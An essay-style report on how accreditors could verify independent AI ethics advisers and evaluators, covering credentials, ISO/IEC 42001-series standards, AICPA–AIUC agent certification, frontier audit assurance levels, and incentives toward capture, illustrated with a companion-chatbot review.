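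The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, because the company wouldn't employ the evaluators and couldn't dismiss them. Liability might also change what companies want from paid advisers. A developer that has to pay for the harm its model does to strangers has a financial reason to learn about the danger beforehand, so a flattering report would be worth less to it. But most of the draft's measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, and the draft has only one Republican backer.

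Government evaluators would still answer to an administration with its own interests. An administration that wanted American companies to stay ahead of China might prefer not to hear that a leading model needed another six months of work. The evaluators would need some protection from their superiors, such as fixed terms and a duty to report to Congress as well as to their own department.

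## What accreditation could and could not verify

Someone has to decide who is fit to carry out an evaluation, whoever pays for it. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write that neither the criteria nor the institutions for accrediting AI evaluators exist yet. That is slightly too strong, because accreditors already check the firms that certify companies' AI management systems. But an accreditor of AI ethics advisers would first have to choose what to assess.

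An accreditor could try to verify five things. The terms of an engagement are the easiest to check, because they are in writing, and the engagement's effect is the hardest.

| What the accreditor checks | Evidence to ask for | How someone could fake it | What stays unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's knowledge | A supervised exam and a record of past cases | Memorizing answers, or getting a friend to vouch for the cases | Whether the person has good moral judgement |
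| A firm's competence | Staff qualifications, procedures, and results on test files with planted faults | Writing procedures nobody follows, or giving the test files to the best staff | How the firm would handle a problem unlike the test |
| The terms of an engagement | The contract, the published scope and all payments between the parties | An unwritten promise of more work | Whether the adviser softened a finding to please the client |
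| The conduct of the work | Notes, data, drafts and a second reviewer's findings | Tidying the file before the inspection | What the client never showed the adviser |
| The effect of the work | Dated plans from before the advice, compared with the finished product | Planning a bad feature in order to drop it on advice | What the company would have done anyway |

### Two credentials for individuals

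ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for organizations that certify people, requires them to base their exams on an analysis of the job and to keep certification separate from any training they sell. An accreditor applying it would catch several of the faults that Fox found in the weaker of the two hospital ethics certificates, such as open-book exams given within the seller's own courses. The accreditor wouldn't find out whether people who pass give better advice.

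Fox's tests also apply to AI credentials. Candidates earn the IAPP's certificate in AI governance by passing a multiple-choice exam, which cost non-members $799 in 2025. They don't have to take the IAPP's course, so the certificate passes the test on separating assessment from training. It does worse on practice, because candidates need no experience and holders can renew every two years through continuing education. The American accreditor ANAB has approved several of the IAPP's privacy certificates under ISO/IEC 17024. This approval covers only the certificates it names, so an employer should check whether it includes the one in AI governance.

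IEEE, the engineers' association, certifies products and people under the name CertifAIEd. In 2025 its certificate for professionals lasted three years and required a year's experience of using AI at work. A recruiter who had spent a year screening applicants with AI would qualify for the exam without ever having advised anyone on ethics, whereas the hospital certificate requires 400 hours of the work it certifies.

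Kalkar and colleagues suggest the IAPP's certificate as a model for a "Certified Evaluation Professional", with specialist versions for different sectors. They also want evaluators to prove their skill on practical tests, as forensic scientists do. These tests would make up for much of what the IAPP's exam leaves out.

### Firms and the standards above them

Three ISO standards on how organizations handle AI are easy to confuse. ISO/IEC 42001 describes an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks a company uses to control its AI. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect people. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the firms that audit and certify companies' AI management systems.

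A national accreditor, ANAB, oversees those firms. According to Sensiba, an American accounting firm, ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 work in September 2024 and accredited Sensiba the following May. So ANAB checks Sensiba, Sensiba checks a client's management system, and the client checks its own AI.

The accreditation chain is useful, but it checks the product only indirectly. Suppose the company with the companion chatbot for elderly people has a good procedure for assessing harm to users. It follows the procedure, learns that heavy users may become isolated, and has a senior manager sign a form accepting the risk. The company could well keep its certificate, and nobody in the chain would have examined the outside ethicist who advised on the launch.

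An accreditor could examine such advisers with a method used in forensic laboratories. Kalkar and colleagues describe proficiency tests that organizers slip into routine work, so that the people under test don't know which cases are real. GAO tested research ethics boards undercover in much the same way. The accreditor could invent a company and send an advisory firm its trial data with three planted faults, for example a missing age group, a consent form that contradicts the product, and a fall in users' contact with their families. It would count how many faults the firm reported and ignore its opinion on whether to launch the product.

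Kalkar and colleagues would approve firms only for defined kinds of work, so approval to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms wouldn't cover work on cyberattacks. They would also let a small firm show detailed protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations instead of hiring a compliance team. This would help keep fixed certification costs from driving small firms out, though running invented companies would also be expensive.

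### The terms of an engagement

AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, the association of research organizations that called for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. It covers individual evaluations of the most capable models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarizes its main conditions. The evaluator needs enough technical access, at least the freedom to put any question to the model and ideally a view of its internals. The evaluator also needs enough computing power and time for exploratory tests, and must control the scope, the methods and how the results are presented.

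AEF-1 also prohibits payment that depends on the result and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Under its rules, anyone who holds shares in the developer directly, or whose close family does, should stay out of the evaluation.

An accreditor could check most of this by reading the contract, the payment records and a few declarations, but contracts leave some things out. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed their own tests, but depended on others for computing power, data, funding or access to models, never had more than partial independence. Even with a flawless contract, an evaluator knows that a developer who gives free computing credits may be able to withdraw them before the next evaluation. An accreditor should therefore ask whether the evaluator could repeat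 the work next year without the developer's goodwill, which few could do at present.

Someone outside the contract may also hold the evidence. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside developer for data about its algorithm. When the state's auditor asked for that data, the agency couldn't supply it completely or on time. Many companies that sell AI products build them on another company's model, so an adviser with full access to the client may still learn little about how the model behaves.

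Kalkar and colleagues recommend letting evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. This rule also makes sense for ethics advice, because a company would gain less by withholding its trial data if the published report said "we could not assess the effect on users because the company did not provide the data".

### Inspecting finished work

Accountants inspect one another's work. The American accountants' professional body told the government that an independent outsider reviews firms' quality systems and work every three years (AICPA, 2025). The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), set up after the Enron scandal, inspects audits of companies listed on American stock markets. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar body for AI, which would examine some engagements at random and others because the stakes are high or there has been a credible complaint.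 An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and one that failed repeatedly could not take new work.

Random checks are good at finding firms that are often careless. Suppose an accreditor re-examines two of the 20 reviews a firm does each year, chosen at random. If ten of the 20 were careless, the accreditor would pick at least one of them 76% of the time. If the firm was careless only with its two most valuable clients, the figure falls to 19%. A firm has the most reason to be gentle with those clients, so the accreditor should also select some reviews by the size of the fee.

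The inspector also has to check that the evidence fits the claim. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, compare AI audits with those in aerospace, where auditors are independent, follow a traceable process, and test for faults at the level where they occur. If two safe components could fail together, the auditor tests them together. Davis and colleagues found 58 documents on AI audits that examine the whole system rather than only the model, and nearly two-thirds of them proposed a method without applying an existing one. For the chatbot, testing the underlying language model would provide little evidence about loneliness, which may depend more on how often the app sends notifications.

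Companies can also prepare for tests they have seen. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". An inspector could check whether a firm had kept its tests secret in this way. An ethics review is much harder to keep secret from the client, because the adviser has to talk to the people who made the product.

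### Whether the advice changed anything

An accreditor can check whether a company did what it said it did. If the company announces that it followed advice to remove late-night notifications, someone can install the app and see whether any still arrive. To check whether the advice caused the change, the accreditor would need plans that the company filed before the adviser started.

Even then, a company that expected a review could file a plan with some bad features it never meant to keep. An unusually long list of last-minute improvements might reveal this, but a modest one wouldn't. The accreditor would also still not know whether elderly users were better off. Only a comparison like the trial with randomly chosen companies could show whether advice helps, and it would show this for advisers as a group, so no accreditor could honestly certify that a particular adviser makes products safer.

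### The accountants' certificate for AI agents

The most ambitious new scheme checks products. On 19 October 2026, AICPA announced a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a firm whose business includes insurance for AI agents. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. The offering combines SOC 2, an established type of accountants' report on a company's controls over security and related matters, with AIUC-1, a standard for testing AI agents. Desai notes that it includes new technical tests every quarter.

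The scheme is still a pilot, with a full launch expected in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Half of it is also under revision, since CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) reports that AICPA is taking comments on new SOC 2 criteria until 15 January 2027.

In August 2026 the accounting firm KPMG obtained an AIUC-1 certificate for aIQ Capture, an AI agent that interviews KPMG's staff by voice and turns their expertise into material the firm can use for clients. KPMG (2026) says the agent went through more than 900 technical tests, including tests of whether it invents facts and whether hidden instructions can hijack it. KPMG's Aisha Tahirkheli told CFO Dive that the certificate is "evidence of rigor" but doesn't provide "immunity from risks".

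An ethics adviser might have asked whether employees can refuse the aIQ Capture interview, and whether an employee who hands over 20 years of experience becomes easier to replace. A certificate for security, reliability and governance controls could be accurate without settling either question. Quarterly retesting answers the common objection that AI certificates go out of date, and 900 tests provide far more evidence than a multiple-choice exam.

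The scheme's weak point is its oversight of assessors. Sensiba (2026) announced in November that it had become a fully accredited assessor for AIUC-1. The same organization appears to write the standard and approve the firms that apply it, whereas ISO publishes 42001 and separate national bodies accredit the certifiers. Insurance may partly make up for this, because if AIUC insures the agents it certifies, it loses money when a lax test passes a faulty one. But liability insurance covers harm that someone can sue over, so an insurer is unlikely to lose money when an elderly user gradually stops phoning her daughter.

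### Four levels of confidence

In January 2026 a large group of researchers proposed a system for auditing the companies that develop the most capable models (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how confident the auditor can be. Its cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors could find | What they could still miss |
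|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2 (moderate) | Several months, $1 million or more | Sloppy safety work and cherry-picked test results | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3 (high) | Several years, possibly several million dollars a year | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself |
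| 4 (very high) | Continuous, possibly several million dollars a year | Even fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

They recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The third and fourth weren't feasible when they wrote, though they thought the third might be possible by early 2027 with enough investment. They mainly want to avoid true findings that mislead. For example, an auditor may establish that a company's best-known product is safe while the company uses a riskier version internally, or approve a configuration that the company changes a week later.

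Independence rules become stricter as the level rises. The main ones are:

- Lead auditors hold no shares directly in the company, and other team members disclose theirs.
- Audit firms keep audits strictly separate from consulting and avoid depending heavily on one client.
- People who move between an auditor and a developer wait for a cooling-off period.
- Auditors and companies use standard, public terms, so a company can't shop for a lenient auditor.
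- From the third level, the money comes from someone other than the audited company.

Some of these rules will be hard to apply. In other industries, a client becomes a concern when it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm that earned equal fees from the six companies that signed the White House accord, and had no other clients, would get almost 17% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and suggest that AI may need a higher limit. The payment rule would exclude Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic from the third level, while METR, which is funded by donations, could meet it.

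Many of the co-authors work for organizations that these rules would affect, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC. The proposal is therefore partly an example of a profession drafting its own rules, as hospital ethicists did. Even so, it is more demanding than anything those organizations' clients have fully accepted.

The levels would suit ethics advice as well. An adviser who spent three weeks reviewing documents the client chose could say so in a standard phrase at the top of the report. Readers could then see that the advice was based on very little evidence, even if they didn't understand the advice itself.

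### The chatbot review under accredited terms

The ethicist who reviewed the companion chatbot worked under ordinary consulting terms. Suppose an accreditor required different ones. The company would pay a fixed fee in advance and publish the scope of the review, including what it leaves out. It couldn't veto findings, and it would have to give written reasons for rejecting any recommendation. It could mention the review in publicity only with a link to the scope and findings, and it couldn't dismiss the adviser without six months' notice.

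Most of these terms have precedents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists access, security, independence and legal protection as the main subjects for such a contract. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluated companies to document their response to each finding, and want unresolved disputes to stay visible in the record. Members of Meta's Oversight Board have stronger protection than a notice period, because no one can end their contracts without the agreement of trustees who serve fixed terms.

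| Step towards capture | Ordinary terms | Accredited terms | Blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the adviser | The company picks one of five sympathetic ethicists | The same | No |
| Setting the question | It leaves out features that prolong conversations, and outsiders don't know | It can still leave them out, but must say so publicly | Partly |
| Keeping findings secret | The contract forbids her to tell anyone | She can publish what she found | Yes, for anything she saw |
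| Hoping for more work | A harsh report costs her £36,000 on average | A harsh report costs her £30,000 on average | Barely |
| Ignoring the advice | Nobody outside hears of it | The company publishes its reasons | Partly |
| Using her name | "Reviewed by a certified ethicist" | The same words, with a link to the scope and findings | Mostly |
| Paying the certifying body | Employees take its courses and the company sponsors its conference | The same | No |

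This time, the company announces that she will review the privacy settings and the notice telling users they are talking to a machine, but not the features that prolong conversations. A charity for older people asks why those features are excluded. The company may widen the scope to avoid embarrassment, or it may ignore the charity. Either way, she sees in the trial data that the heaviest users are phoning their families less, and she can publish that. If she recommends a delay, the company has to reply in writing. It might say that the data are ambiguous and monitoring will be enough, and then launch on the planned date.

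The launch still goes ahead under the accredited terms, but families, journalists and regulators get the finding about phone calls, which never left the company under the ordinary contract.

But she may still not recommend the delay, because the terms protect little of the future income she hopes for. Six months' notice covers only the first £15,000 of the £90,000 she hopes to earn over three years. A harsh report still makes her 40 percentage points more likely to lose the other £75,000, so honesty costs her £30,000 on average instead of £36,000. Paying one year's fee in advance makes little difference either.

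A single three-year contract would work better if it couldn't be renewed and the company paid the whole £90,000 to an independent trustee at the start. She would then have nothing to gain from this client by being lenient. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends rotating evaluators for a related reason, that people who return to the same company become familiar with it. She might still worry that other companies would read her report and avoid her. No contract with one client can reduce that worry, but a lottery and a central fund would.

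Advisers and their clients could also cheat. A manager could hire three advisers and publish only the most favorable report. An accreditor could detect this by making advisers register every engagement before it begins, because it would then see two registered reviews without published reports. A manager could also promise an adviser future work at a sister company. The accreditor would seldom catch this unless it could see payments from the whole corporate group for a few years afterwards.

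### Whether clients would accept such terms

Many companies would refuse a verifier's terms if they could. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organizations apply for official recognition as independent verifiers of AI, but no company has to use one. A company that dislikes a recognized verifier's terms can hire someone else or go without verification.

Illinois has gone further by requiring frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits and publish summaries from January 2028, according to MINT Research. Kalkar and colleagues report that the audits must be annual and that the auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developer. Because developers will still commission and pay for the audits, much will depend on what "financially independent" means.

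Under Connecticut's pilot, companies that pass verification can use the result as supporting evidence if someone sues them. That should attract clients, but it could also protect a company that paid for a shallow review. Brundage and colleagues warn against giving companies legal protection in exchange for weak audits by unqualified people.

For ordinary ethics advice, the accreditor could let companies get frank, confidential advice on any terms they liked, as long as they never mentioned it in public. A company that wanted to tell customers that an ethicist had reviewed its product would have to accept the accreditor's full terms. The accreditor could enforce this rule only by suing companies that misused its certification mark, so it couldn't stop HireVue or anyone else from quoting an unaccredited consultant.

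A company's refusal to accept the terms would mean little at first, because most companies would refuse. If half the companies selling companion chatbots accepted, customers could reasonably wonder why the other half hadn't. A large buyer, such as a health service, could speed this up by buying only from companies that had accepted.

### Who checks the accreditor

Official approval didn't stop credit rating agencies from failing before the 2008 financial crisis. Kalkar and colleagues recount how banks paid government-designated agencies to rate their securities, and could go to another agency if the first refused the top rating. Investors could tell from the designation that an agency had official standing, but the agency still had a reason to please the bank.

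An accreditor can have a similar problem if it is funded by the firms it approves. Suppose 50 advisory firms each pay it £20,000 a year. If it expels five for careless work, it loses a tenth of its income. The PCAOB avoids this because its money comes from listed companies and brokers, not from the audit firms it inspects. When it bars an auditor, the auditor's clients hire another one and keep paying the PCAOB's fee. An AI accreditor could charge the companies that use ethics advice in the same way, but it would need a law to make unwilling companies pay.

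Brundage and colleagues would give people from outside the AI and auditing industries significant representation on the accreditor's board, and let several governments appoint and remove board members. Kalkar and colleagues would have one body approve evaluators. A separately governed body, which neither the evaluators nor the companies would help run, would hold the money and assign the work. These arrangements make capture harder, but people with enough expertise to judge AI evaluators will often have worked with them.

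Published results help only if readers can interpret them. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the PCAOB's 2025 inspections found significantly fewer cases of auditors gathering too little evidence to support their opinion than its 2024 inspections did. The audits may have improved, or the inspectors may have become more lenient, and readers can't determine which from the figures alone. An accreditor could find out by mixing a few old files into each year's inspections, with the names changed and the known faults left in. If this year's inspectors found fewer of those faults than their predecessors had, the accreditor would know that its standards had slipped.
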